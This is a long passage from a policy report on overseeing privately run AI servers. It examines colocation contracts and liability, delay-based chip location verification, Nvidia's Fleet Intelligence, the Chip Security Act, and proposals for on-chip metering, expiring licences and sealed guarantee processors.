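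Morrison Foerster recommends that data-centre operators review their customer checks and contracts in light of the rule. It also recommends that operators with several sites consider separating computing for Chinese-owned companies from the rest. A colocation provider could do this only by asking its tenants who their customers are, and it could do little to check the answers.

Suppose a former employee tells the provider that the company is using the model to plan a crime. The provider could question the company or go to the police. If its contract resembled Equinix's, the provider would have to keep customer information confidential unless the law or the exercise of its own rights required disclosure. Equinix's acceptable-use policy also lets it identify a suspected violator to the authorities. Telling the police about a specific suspected crime probably carries little legal risk, much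 less than sending a ministry an unrequested list of every tenant with AI servers.

Cutting the tenant off is riskier. Equinix's contract lets it act quickly in a few situations. A customer whose equipment creates a fire hazard or interferes with the building has an hour to respond, and one that doesn't pay has ten days after notice. For other serious breaches, Equinix must normally give the customer 30 days to fix the problem before it terminates the order.

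The acceptable-use policy seems to permit suspension without that wait, but the contract prevails if the two conflict, so a tenant could argue that the 30 days apply. Equinix could reply that the policy only adds requirements, which by its own terms is not a conflict. A provider that suspended service without waiting, based only on one person's accusation, would risk a court siding with the tenant.

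Cutting a tenant's power could also be an expensive mistake for the provider. At the B300 rental prices that SemiAnalysis lists, renting replacements for 144 accelerators for 30 days would cost the tenant between $234,000 and $311,000, not counting losses from interrupted work. Equinix limits compensation for ordinary power failures to credits worth at most one month's charges. If Equinix cut the power deliberately, the tenant would probably argue that this limit did not apply.

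Refusing a customer at the start is much safer. Equinix has no obligation to accept an order, whereas an electricity utility usually has a duty to serve. A provider can also let a contract run out. In April 2026, network engineers complained about non-renewals in a Chicago building in a mailing-list thread that includes *Digital Realty- Non Renewal* (Hammett, 2026). The thread is anecdotal evidence, and the complaints were not about AI misuse. Either way, the tenant keeps its servers and the model on them. When an Equinix order ends, the customer has ten days to remove its equipment.

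### Liability for what tenants do

Courts have been reluctant to blame a company for crimes by its customers that it did not know about. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by offering the group behind it the same services as everyone else and failing to remove the group. Colocation is a different business, but a provider that treats all tenants alike could make a similar argument.

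A German case illustrates when a provider may be criminally liable for what it hosts. The operators of the CyberBunker data centre hosted drug markets and other illegal sites. In 2021 a court in Trier convicted eight people of belonging to a criminal organisation but acquitted them of assisting about 249,000 offences by customers, because prosecutors had not proved that they knew of the individual crimes.

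The risk of liability gives an honest provider a reason not to look too closely at its tenants. If it inspects them and misses something, a victim may argue that it should have known. If it finds something and delays acting, its position is worse. A government that wanted providers to investigate would have to protect those that check in good faith and specify exactly what they must look for.

Making providers liable for everything their tenants' AI does would be a poor alternative. Providers cannot see what that AI does, so they would have to judge tenants by their size, reputation or nationality. Young, unknown companies would struggle to find space under this screening, which would also miss a dishonest employee at a well-known company.

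### Where a refused tenant could go

A provider that asks more questions than its competitors may lose customers to them. According to UK government figures, ten operators earn 80% of the UK industry's revenue and control two-thirds of its working capacity, so an agreement among them would cover most of the market. But smaller operators control the remaining third, roughly 670 megawatts of the UK's total of about 2 gigawatts (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026, *Data centres*). The tenant in the example needs 0.28 megawatts, so one of them could probably house it even if they have little room to spare.

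A legal duty would deal with this better than a voluntary agreement if it also covered small sites. The UK Bill would leave out shared data centres below 1 MW, which is enough to power seven of these racks. In August Baroness Kidron proposed letting Ofcom include smaller ones if an incident there could seriously affect the economy or daily life (UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026)). A small site with a single suspicious tenant probably would not meet that test.

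The tenant could also move the machines to its own building. Under the Bill, a company could run 71 racks for its own use and stay below the 10 MW threshold. The EU's energy rules are stricter because their 500 kW threshold also applies to companies' own data centres, but three racks would still fall below it. Building a suitable room takes time and money, particularly for liquid cooling, and Clark and colleagues note that a grid connection in the UK can take years. This would hinder a company with fifty racks far more than one with a single eight-accelerator server, which could run in many ordinary office buildings.

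## Can a chip prove where it is?

A colocation provider can check in person that a rack is still there, but a chip designer or export official may be thousands of kilometres away and needs another method. GPS is little help because its signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through data centre walls, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. The leading proposals instead measure how long a chip takes to answer a message.

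### From delay to distance

An advanced AI chip already holds a secret cryptographic key for attestation, which means making signed statements about the device's identity, firmware or software. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that a signature came from that chip. Location verification combines this key with a "landmark", a trusted server at a known place:

1. The landmark sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
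2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns the result.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature. Nobody can prepare the answer in advance, because the number is different each time.
4. The landmark converts the delay into a maximum distance.

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels through ordinary optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second. If a chip's answer to a query arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the sender. A cautious official would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km per second, because radio links and some newer fibres come close to it. This raises the limit to 1,500 km, but the limit then holds whatever equipment carries the signal.

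A quick answer can prove that a chip is near the landmark. A slow answer is inconclusive, because congested networks, indirect cable routes and the time spent computing the signature can also delay a nearby chip's answer. Each extra millisecond adds 100 to 150 km to the chip's maximum possible distance, so officials would need to repeat the measurement and keep the fastest answer.

Suppose a chip in a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, answers a landmark in Kuala Lumpur in 6 milliseconds. Even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, the chip must be within 900 km of Kuala Lumpur. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 1,900 km away, so the chip isn't there or on the Chinese mainland. Ruling out China is harder from Hanoi, which is only about 140 km from the Chinese border. A landmark there would need an answer in less than a millisecond.

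Several landmarks can narrow the area. If two of them are 1,500 km apart and each places the chip within 1,000 km, the chip must be where the two circles overlap, an area about 500 km wide and 1,300 km long. Software can also combine the delays to estimate the chip's most likely position, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes. This estimate is more precise than the overlap but less secure, because it also treats long delays as evidence.

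Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that, according to Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), location verification is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which building it is in.

### Trials on real chips

There is little published evidence from real accelerators. Avellar and Grunewald report that a "rudimentary" version has worked on Nvidia H100s, and Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, also mentions demonstrations on H100s. These trials are good evidence that existing chips can answer a landmark without new hardware, but much weaker evidence of how the method would perform across thousands of sites, some with poor connections and some with owners who want to fake their chips' location.

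The method also assumes that the secret key is still inside the chip, because the delay locates whatever device holds the key. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that somebody with physical access to a chip could extract its key. They propose recognising each chip by its hardware "fingerprint" instead, and their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests.

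A fingerprint would be harder than a key to move to another device, but accuracy in a small test may not hold for a large fleet. If the system identified 99.9% of chips correctly, it would still misidentify 100 in every 100,000, and each error could make an honest owner look like a smuggler.

The landmarks need protection too. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an attacker who controls one could falsify its measurements, and that owners could manipulate network delays. The limit based on the speed of light in a vacuum gives some protection against artificially short delays, but not against a compromised landmark.

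### Comparing the ways to check

In CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen judged methods of locating chips by their verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. They favoured delay-based checks, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. Delay-based checks cost less than inspections and would scale better as the number of chips grows.

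Avellar and Grunewald favour a similar combination. The table gives their ratings for five ways of checking where a chip is.

| Method | What happens | Rated effectiveness | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay-based check | A landmark times the chip's signed answer | High | The chip must be installed and online |
| On-site inspection | An inspector checks machines and serial numbers | High | Takes a lot of staff time |
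| Random return request | The owner sends a named chip to a US embassy or similar office, for example within 48 hours | High | The office needs secure storage and trained staff |
| Video inspection | An inspector watches through cameras or directs a live tour | Medium | AI can generate a convincing false picture |
| Document check | An auditor follows a chip through its sale and shipping papers | Low | People can forge papers |

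CSET is less enthusiastic about returning chips by post, which it considers less robust than delay-based checks. It is also more guarded about delay-based checks, concluding that they would help enforcement by producing leads and raising smugglers' costs but have "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention.

Neither judgement is based on a large trial, but CSET's more cautious one seems better supported. A delay-based check cannot follow a chip while it is in a crate or warehouse, and many diversions happen then. Separate trackers can cover part of that gap. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American authorities had secretly put them in some shipments of AI servers.

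The technology itself is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the firmware and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for a network of landmarks. At $12.5 million, the network would cost about 5% of BIS's budget, or $125 a year per chip if it covered 100,000 chips. CSET calls the cost of a full system "feasible but non-trivial".

Following up on alerts could be the bigger burden. Suppose 1% of 100,000 chips fail to respond each month because of repairs, power cuts or network faults. That would produce 12,000 alerts a year, about eight times the number of end-use checks BIS made in 2023. Staff could resolve many of them with a phone call, and one faulty connection might explain hundreds, but smugglers could give the same explanations as honest owners.

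CSET recommends letting companies try different methods before BIS decides whether to require one. One body would know each chip's intended location even after a resale, and a third party certified by BIS would run the landmarks to avoid conflicts of interest. Tracking resales works only if each new owner reports the purchase.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

The largest known system of this kind is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, which also has other uses. Nvidia introduced it in December 2025 as a voluntary tool for data-centre owners. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, describes it as a free service that Nvidia manages and that is available as an open-source project. Owners can use it to see their GPUs around the world on one screen, monitor their health and check their integrity cryptographically.

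The customer installs software that sends readings from its servers to Nvidia's service. When Nvidia introduced the tool, it said the software could monitor, among other things, power use, utilisation, memory bandwidth, errors and software settings, but could not change how a GPU works. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the tool assesses location from server readings and communication delays. Nvidia therefore learns how busy the machines are as well as where they are.

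Using the tool has gradually become less voluntary. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cited a report that cloud providers in the region had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners. The requirement for non-US neoclouds followed on 30 November. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia intends the tool's checks to support BIS audits but gave no start date.

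*Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that described the wider compliance programme as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. Nvidia's public account of smuggling has also changed since May 2025, when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it".

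Nvidia reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Chinese companies reportedly ordered two million H200s for 2026, about twenty times as many. Most of the GPUs covered also belong to owners who chose to join, and those owners are probably the least likely to be smuggling.

A smuggler would not install the software, so Nvidia has to compare the chips that report with the chips it sold. It can do this for a neocloud that buys from it directly, and could refuse further sales if too many chips were missing. The comparison is harder when the chips went through several resellers. The new requirement leaves out American neoclouds as well as private owners.

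CSET's point about conflicts of interest applies here, since Nvidia would look bad if it found large numbers of its chips missing. BIS audits could reduce this conflict if officials can see the raw records, including failed checks, not just Nvidia's conclusions.

Resellers may accept the tool if it speeds up sales. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the American server firm International Computer Concepts, told Martin that his company would use Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers in Malaysia get approval for GPUs. He also worried that the new export rules were "vilifying an entire region" and slowing business with customers who had already passed proper checks.

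### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would legally require checks like these on exported chips. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, it covers classifications 3A090 and 4A090, which the export controls also use. Exporters would have to report credible evidence that somebody had diverted or tampered with a product.

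The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to none in March 2026. Its main requirement, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered products exported to a foreign country or transferred within one. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks for illegal diversion "to the maximum extent practicable".

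The original bill had a 180-day deadline and specifically called for location verification mechanisms. The committee's version gives the Commerce Department more choice, since both delay-based checks and periodic audits at the buyer's site would qualify. Rehman, a blogger who admits having no legal experience, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be a surprise, so an owner could move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrive. The objection is sound, although the Commerce Department could require surprise visits in the detailed rules.

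Congress could pass the Chip Security Act as part of the annual defence bill, the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act. According to a news report reproduced by Senator Jim Banks' office in July (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026), the Act would be in a package of amendments to the Senate's defence bill, alongside two other chip bills. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026).

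The Act was still under negotiation on 18 November, and Rehman expected the final text of the defence bill in December. The Act was therefore not yet law when Nvidia announced its own requirement. If negotiators leave the Act out of the defence bill and Congress doesn't pass it separately, it will lapse in early January, when the current Congress ends.

### Would it work at scale?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the Act in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that they could "of course" do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) adds that the representatives never put this in writing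 and that Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm it.

Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence less than three weeks later is stronger evidence than the private conversation, because a company would be unlikely to impose a tool on its own customers if it thought the basic idea could not work. The decision doesn't show how often the tool would miss a smuggled chip or how many honest owners it would flag.

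CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written by supporters of the 2025 bill, describes a Catch-22 in which trade associations wanted proof that the technology worked at a global scale before any law required it, but opposed the deployment that would provide that proof. The gradual introduction that CSET suggests would deal with most of this disagreement.

The trade associations also pointed out that many data centres are "air-gapped", meaning they have no connection to outside networks. CAIS Action Fund replies that such sites could use inspections, or certifications by an American company that keeps secure control of the chips. This would let them comply, but it would require the labour that delay-based checks were supposed to save.

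Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that the bill does not match how companies build, deploy and move chips. The criticism is strongest for used chips, because a legitimate buyer may receive one whose previous owner never updated the records.

Another industry group, the Information Technology Industry Council, warned that tracking could make American chip companies less competitive. Supporters reply that reliable checks would let the government allow more exports to friendly countries. That depends on BIS relaxing its licensing rules, because otherwise foreign buyers would take on a new obligation without getting easier access to chips.

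### Could tracking become control?

In August 2025, Nvidia stated its position in a blog post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way into a device, and a kill switch lets somebody disable it remotely. Many security researchers have long opposed both because criminals or hostile governments could also find and use them.

Critics of the Act often mention the Clipper Chip, an American encryption device from the 1990s that gave the government a way to read users' messages. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found a flaw that undermined this access, and the government later abandoned the project. CAIS Action Fund replies that a location check is different because it needs only a software update and cannot read the owner's data. It adds that companies would hold the location records and notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion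 or tampering.

The distinction is sound for a simple delay-based check, because signing a random number reveals nothing about the model or its prompts. But any service that communicates with thousands of valuable machines needs good security, and thieves would have as much reason to steal its location records as a central register of buyers. Fleet Intelligence also collects more data than a location check needs.

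Under one clause of the Act, nobody may interpret it as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside an approved area.) The government therefore could not use the Act to demand a kill switch, but the clause does not ban Nvidia from adding one or Congress from requiring one later. CAIS Action Fund quotes this clause but overstates it by writing that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches.

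Critics have some reason to fear that tracking would be a first step toward tighter controls. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the 2024 report behind much of the delay-based proposal, suggested that regulators might one day remotely lock or slow down chips in restricted locations. Foster intends to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs. These plans explain why owners might want firmer limits than a clause about interpretation, though they don't make a location check dangerous in itself.

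### China's objections

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 over alleged backdoor risks in the H20, its chip for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips and asked the company to explain itself and provide supporting documents. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Chinese state media later described the H20 as unsafe, and officials discouraged companies from buying it.

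The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor. China also had a commercial reason to raise the alarm, because it wants companies to buy chips from domestic firms such as Huawei. Still, a Chinese hospital or bank could reasonably worry about hardware over which a foreign company, subject to American law, has some control. The US government restricts Chinese equipment in American telephone networks because of similar concerns.

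Supporters can reply that a lawful buyer has little to hide, since BIS normally already knows the buyer's address from the export licence. They can also point out that outsiders can inspect Fleet Intelligence's open-source code. Neither reply fully answers the objection, because Nvidia doesn't publish the source code of all the firmware inside its chips, and a promise that today's software only measures location doesn't cover the next update.

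China could also weaken the checks by telling companies to block them or by restricting traffic to foreign landmarks. Chips sold there legally would then stop responding. American officials would have to decide whether to treat this as a breach by the buyer or as obedience to local law, and repeated disputes could push more customers towards Chinese chips. Checks in other countries could continue, so Chinese opposition would interfere less with detecting chips that go missing from Malaysia or Singapore.

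### A domestic rack that never moves

Location verification would reveal very little about a private operator in the US. Suppose a company in Columbus, Ohio, runs Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own server. The Chip Security Act would not require a check, because nobody has exported the server. If the owner joined Fleet Intelligence voluntarily, each successful check would show that the server was still near Columbus.

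Even at CSET's best accuracy, a location check would only place the chip within a circle of about 3,200 square kilometres, an area larger than Luxembourg. The company could sell the server to another firm across town without changing the result. It could also let a customer in Shanghai use the model over the internet, since the check doesn't locate users.

Checking the location of domestic chips could help with theft and illegal exports. A mechanism added only to lawfully exported chips would miss the route prosecutors described in the Florida and Houston cases. Nvidia would have to build the mechanism into domestic chips too, and someone would have to notice when a chip stopped responding from its expected location.

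But private AI also works offline. A law firm might disconnect its machine to protect client files, and a smuggler might do so to avoid detection. Neither machine would respond to the landmark, so an official would have to visit or ask for other evidence to tell them apart.

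## Can a chip record or limit what it is used for?

A location check doesn't show what a server is being used for, so researchers have proposed chips that record their own use or stop working unless someone renews their permission to run. The proposals range in ambition from reading counters that chips already contain to sealing each chip in a box with a second processor that checks everything going in and out.

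### Counters that already exist

Modern accelerators already record much of their own activity. According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Nvidia's H100 tracks its operations, instructions, memory accesses, power and data exchanges with other chips. Engineers use these figures to find out why a program runs slowly. A regulator could use them to estimate how heavily a private server had been used in a month.

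However, the owner controls the readings. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) warn in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that whoever runs the machine can reset, forge or suppress the counters. No outsider holds a key that protects them, and the chip keeps working if the owner stops reporting. Ansari considers existing counters the cheapest but weakest basis for metering, and suggests them only where operators cooperate.

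Monfared and colleagues tested a way to measure a chip's use without trusting the counters. An outside computer sends the chip a puzzle, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers, and times the answer. If the chip takes longer than usual, it is probably doing other work. The puzzles use power and computing time that the owner has paid for. Monfared and colleagues present the results as indications of use, not proof, and a slow answer does not show which model is running.

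### What attestation can prove

Attestation makes a chip's report harder to forge. The chip signs a record of the firmware it loaded at start-up, using the same built-in secret key that location checks rely on. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes a typical use, in which a company confirms that an accelerator is genuine and running authorised firmware before sending it sensitive data. A chip that never attests still works normally, although a business partner or regulator may withhold something until it does.

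Confidential computing extends this protection to running programs. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes an isolated part of the computer that keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only when needed for a calculation. A hospital could use this to prove that its server had loaded a particular model and safety filter, without handing over patient records.

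Chips on a private rack can't yet reliably record or limit what they are used for. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that most confidential computing still runs on ordinary processors rather than accelerators. Attackers have also repeatedly broken the protected environments it relies on, and Monfared and colleagues point out that Nvidia's version isn't meant to withstand advanced physical attacks. This matters more in a building where the person under inspection owns the chip than in a guarded cloud data centre.

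An inspector could also check which model was used by rerunning the declared model and comparing the outputs. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports predicting the exact outputs of language models on four types of Nvidia chip, including the A100 and H100. The inspector has to know the hardware, software versions and weights, how the chips divided the work, and how many requests they processed together. A match is strong evidence that the declared model produced the answer. But the inspector also needs the prompts. Many private owners bought a server to keep their prompts private, and an owner may have left some out of the record.

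*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway that would make omissions easier to detect. The gateway would compute a short fingerprint of every piece of data that enters or leaves a data centre. The operator would store the data, and an auditor would later pick fingerprints at random and have a secure facility check the data behind them. If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

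Nobody had built the gateway when Cankaya and colleagues published the design. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The full system is meant for sites with around 100,000 accelerators and requires somebody to watch the building for other connections, which would be out of proportion for a company with one server.

### Licences that run out

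An expiring licence reverses the default, because the chip stops unless somebody gives it permission to continue. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a version that a manufacturer could add through a firmware update. A regulator issues a small signed file containing the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's work. The chip then follows four steps:

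1. At start-up, it looks for an unused licence with its own identity number and checks the regulator's signature.
2. It records the licence number, so that the owner cannot use the licence twice, and adds the allowance to a meter.
3. The meter counts down with each tick of the clock.
4. At zero, the chip stops until the owner supplies another licence.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about six and a half days at 1.75 billion cycles per second. The regulator keeps the signing key, and the chip needs only the public key to check licences. The owner of an offline server could email the identity numbers to the regulator and carry the licences back to the machine, so the regulator could still limit the server's use.

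A lapsed licence doesn't have to stop the chip completely. Ansari describes a version from RAND in which the chip slows to 1% of its normal performance. At the rate in SemiAnalysis's benchmark, a server with eight B300s handles 4.2 billion tokens a day, so 1% would leave about 42 million. The drop would ruin a business serving thousands of customers, but the remaining capacity might be enough for one person.

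Intel has already sold licences of this kind. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* cites Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy a licence to unlock certain chip functions. A regulator, though, would be withholding the basic use of a machine that the owner has already bought, rather than extra functions.

Petrie thought in April 2024 that a firmware version could be ready within a year, because the H100 appeared to have the necessary security features. But firmware gives limited protection against an owner with physical access, so *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small security circuits into each new chip. Each circuit controls an essential function, such as routing data, and blocks it when its allowance of operations runs out. The allowance is zero whenever the chip powers on, rises when the circuit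 receives its own permission, and falls with each operation.

The circuits would take up little space. Ten thousand of them, with 40,000 transistors each, would add about 0.5% to the H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari doubts that circuits this small have room for all the protections they would need. Issuing their licences would also take a lot of administration, although software could handle most of it. In one calculation, Petrie assumes 1,000 circuits per chip and two licences per circuit per day, which comes to 16,000 licences a day for an eight-chip server. An owner who keeps the chips offline would need licences that last much longer.

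### A second processor in a sealed box

The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a "guarantee processor" that would sit between the AI chip and the outside world, where it could read all the data and instructions passing through. A tamper-detecting enclosure would surround both processors and the chip's memory. If somebody tried to break in, the enclosure would erase the secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

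The guarantee processor would issue signed receipts for the work it observed. A receipt might record how many operations each of three chips contributed to a result. The processors could combine many receipts into a simpler statement, such as that training a model took less than a set amount of computing, without revealing the model or the data. They could also certify that a company's rack had run only a named model with its safeguards in place.

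The owner, a regulator or a group of governments whose signatures are all required could set the rules. Whoever sets them could, for example, require a firmware update every three months and have the guarantee processor block the chip if the owner misses one. A gentler version would instead apply a permanent set of basic rules after a missed update, which might allow approved models or any work on a sufficiently small cluster.

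Petrie and colleagues exempt small clusters because they consider it largely futile to restrict small-scale computing when bad actors can practically always find some unrestricted machines. Many private deployments could therefore fall outside even the strictest design. Whoever wrote the rules would decide whether an eight-chip server or a 72-chip rack counted as small.

FlexHEG may be more useful for running closed models on private racks. A developer could encrypt its weights so that only approved, sealed chips could run them, with the safeguards still active. A hospital could then use a leading commercial model without sending patient records to the developer, and the developer would not have to trust the hospital with the weights. This would not affect open weights that people have already downloaded.

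### How much of this exists?

Ansari published two surveys in 2026, one of 20 ways to govern AI through hardware and one of 20 ways to govern inference. Both use the same four ratings. Some hardware mechanisms have more than one rating because they come in several versions, so the hardware column gives examples.

| Rating | Hardware | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, inspections, export controls | 15, including token counts, account checks, output filters and rate limits |
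| Near-term | Software location checks, chip registers, identity checks on cloud customers | 2: attested inference, and logs of which parts of a model are active |
| Needs research | On-chip metering, off-switches, guarantee processors | 2: mathematical proofs of which model produced an answer, and a signed hardware certificate for each answer |
| Speculative | Networking limits built into chips, approval of training runs by several parties | 1: power and cost monitoring for each request |

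The inference column looks much more mature, but its ratings describe commercial services. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari based them mainly on documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon Web Services. "Deployable" means that at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology, not that it would withstand cheating. A token count or an output filter works because the company running the model wants it to work, but the owner of a private rack decides whether to install either one.

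Ansari tested the ratings against dishonest deployers, the parties that run the model for its users. Nine of the 20 mechanisms were adequate against a deployer with few resources, two against one with moderate resources, and none against a state. Ansari finds no shared means of monitoring a model that runs on a consumer machine outside any network, and relies instead on controls in the hardware. But most of the controls that would work there, such as metering and off-switches, still need research.

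These ratings are largely one researcher's judgement. A second person independently rated seven of the inference mechanisms, giving the same rating to five and a rating one step more cautious to the other two.

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would take 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip metering, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough. If work started in December 2026, that would mean between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) estimate a similar 3.7 to 7.9 years for guarantee processors built into new chips. That estimate covers only the time until older chips stop being useful for frontier development. Private owners could keep using those chips for inference, as they could any hardware sold before a rule took effect.

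Retrofitting would be faster, and some of the parts are under development. In a recruitment post, jonathan h says that a company called TamperSec is developing secure enclosures to protect AI hardware from physical modification. However, a secure enclosure is only half of the flexHEG design, and Ansari's April survey listed on-chip metering among the mechanisms without a working prototype.

### The same arithmetic for good and bad purposes

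Suppose a security team and a criminal each ask Kimi K3.1 Pro to look for flaws in the same network software. The model has about 104 billion active parameters and performs roughly two operations per active parameter for each token, so a 10,000-token answer takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations for either user. Both might even receive the same answer, and the harm would depend on whether they used it to repair the flaw or exploit it.

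Even a perfect counter could give identical readings for legitimate and criminal use. Petrie and colleagues concede that a flexHEG device would face the same problem, because misuse depends on what people do with a result after it leaves the chip. A more intrusive device could read the prompts, but criminals can describe themselves in those prompts as security researchers. Outside evidence, such as a victim's complaint or a seized computer, would usually reveal more about the purpose.

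However, measurements can distinguish kinds of computing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Kimpson trained software to recognise the permitted work (inference and idling) and flag anything that looked different. The software flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained forbidden training, including training that Kimpson had tried to disguise.

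In a separate test of continuous monitoring, the software detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but at that rate an eight-chip server would produce about 8,000 false alarms a year.

This is the strongest recent evidence that an outsider could check what a chip does without trusting the chip. Its main weakness is scale. Kimpson used a model with 168 million parameters, while Kimi K3.1 Pro has nearly 17,000 times as many and needs several chips. The method also depends on an accurate recording of the permitted work on the owner's hardware.

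A regulator could use such a sensor to enforce a rule that a private server may run models but not train them. The rule would help somewhat, because fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, and Kimpson's tests included a common form of fine-tuning. But the owner could download a model that someone else had already altered, and running it would be ordinary inference, which the rule would allow.

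### What a limit on quantity could still do

A cap on how much a chip can run helps most where harm grows with scale. If a regulator let an eight-B300 server run only a tenth of the time, the server could still handle 420 million tokens a day at the benchmark's pace. That limit would seriously hamper a fraud operation that held conversations with a million people, but it would hardly affect someone who needed one working exploit. A law firm searching its archive might reach the limit before either of them.

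Licences are better at stopping unauthorised owners than unauthorised uses. A stolen or smuggled server would stop working when its allowance ran out, whatever its new owner wanted it for. Licences could also keep a register of owners up to date, because the buyer of a used server would need new licences and so would have a reason to report the sale. The regulator would still have to check that the applicant had the server.

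Limits on linking chips are meant to constrain large training runs. Ansari describes a proposal, which arose from a BIS request for comments, to let chips exchange data at full speed within an approved group but at less than one gigabyte per second outside it. This would make it harder to combine many racks sold for inference into one training cluster, though Ansari warns that newer training methods need much less communication between chips.

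A limit on linking chips would have to be very tight to affect private inference. Kimi K3, which is the same size as K3.1 Pro, needs at least six B300s to hold its 1,561 GB file. A limit of four chips would rule out that version, but four B300s, with 1,152 GB, have enough memory for QuantTrio's compressed copy, which fits on eight H200s with slightly less memory in total. Such a limit would also hinder scientists and engineers who link chips for work unrelated to AI.

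### Nvidia's two attempts to restrict use

Nvidia has tried to control how customers use its gaming cards, once by contract and once by technical means. At the end of 2017 it changed the licence for its GeForce driver, the software that runs the cards, to forbid their use in data centres. The licence made an exception for blockchain processing, which includes cryptocurrency mining.

A contract of this kind can influence a large cloud company, which has lawyers and advertises the hardware it rents out. It has much less effect on a private owner, because Nvidia would have to learn of the breach from somebody else. A company that runs gaming cards under its employees' desks might not break the terms.

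In 2021 miners were buying so many gaming cards that Nvidia added a technical limit, which detected signs of Ethereum mining and roughly halved the cards' speed at it. The limit failed, even though mining should have been a fairly easy target because it repeats one distinctive calculation for hours. Harmful inference is harder to detect because it uses the same kinds of calculation as harmless inference. Petrie argues that a licence would probably be simpler to build than the mining limit because it doesn't have to distinguish between types of work. For the same reason, a licence cannot single out harmful use.

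### Who would hold the switch?

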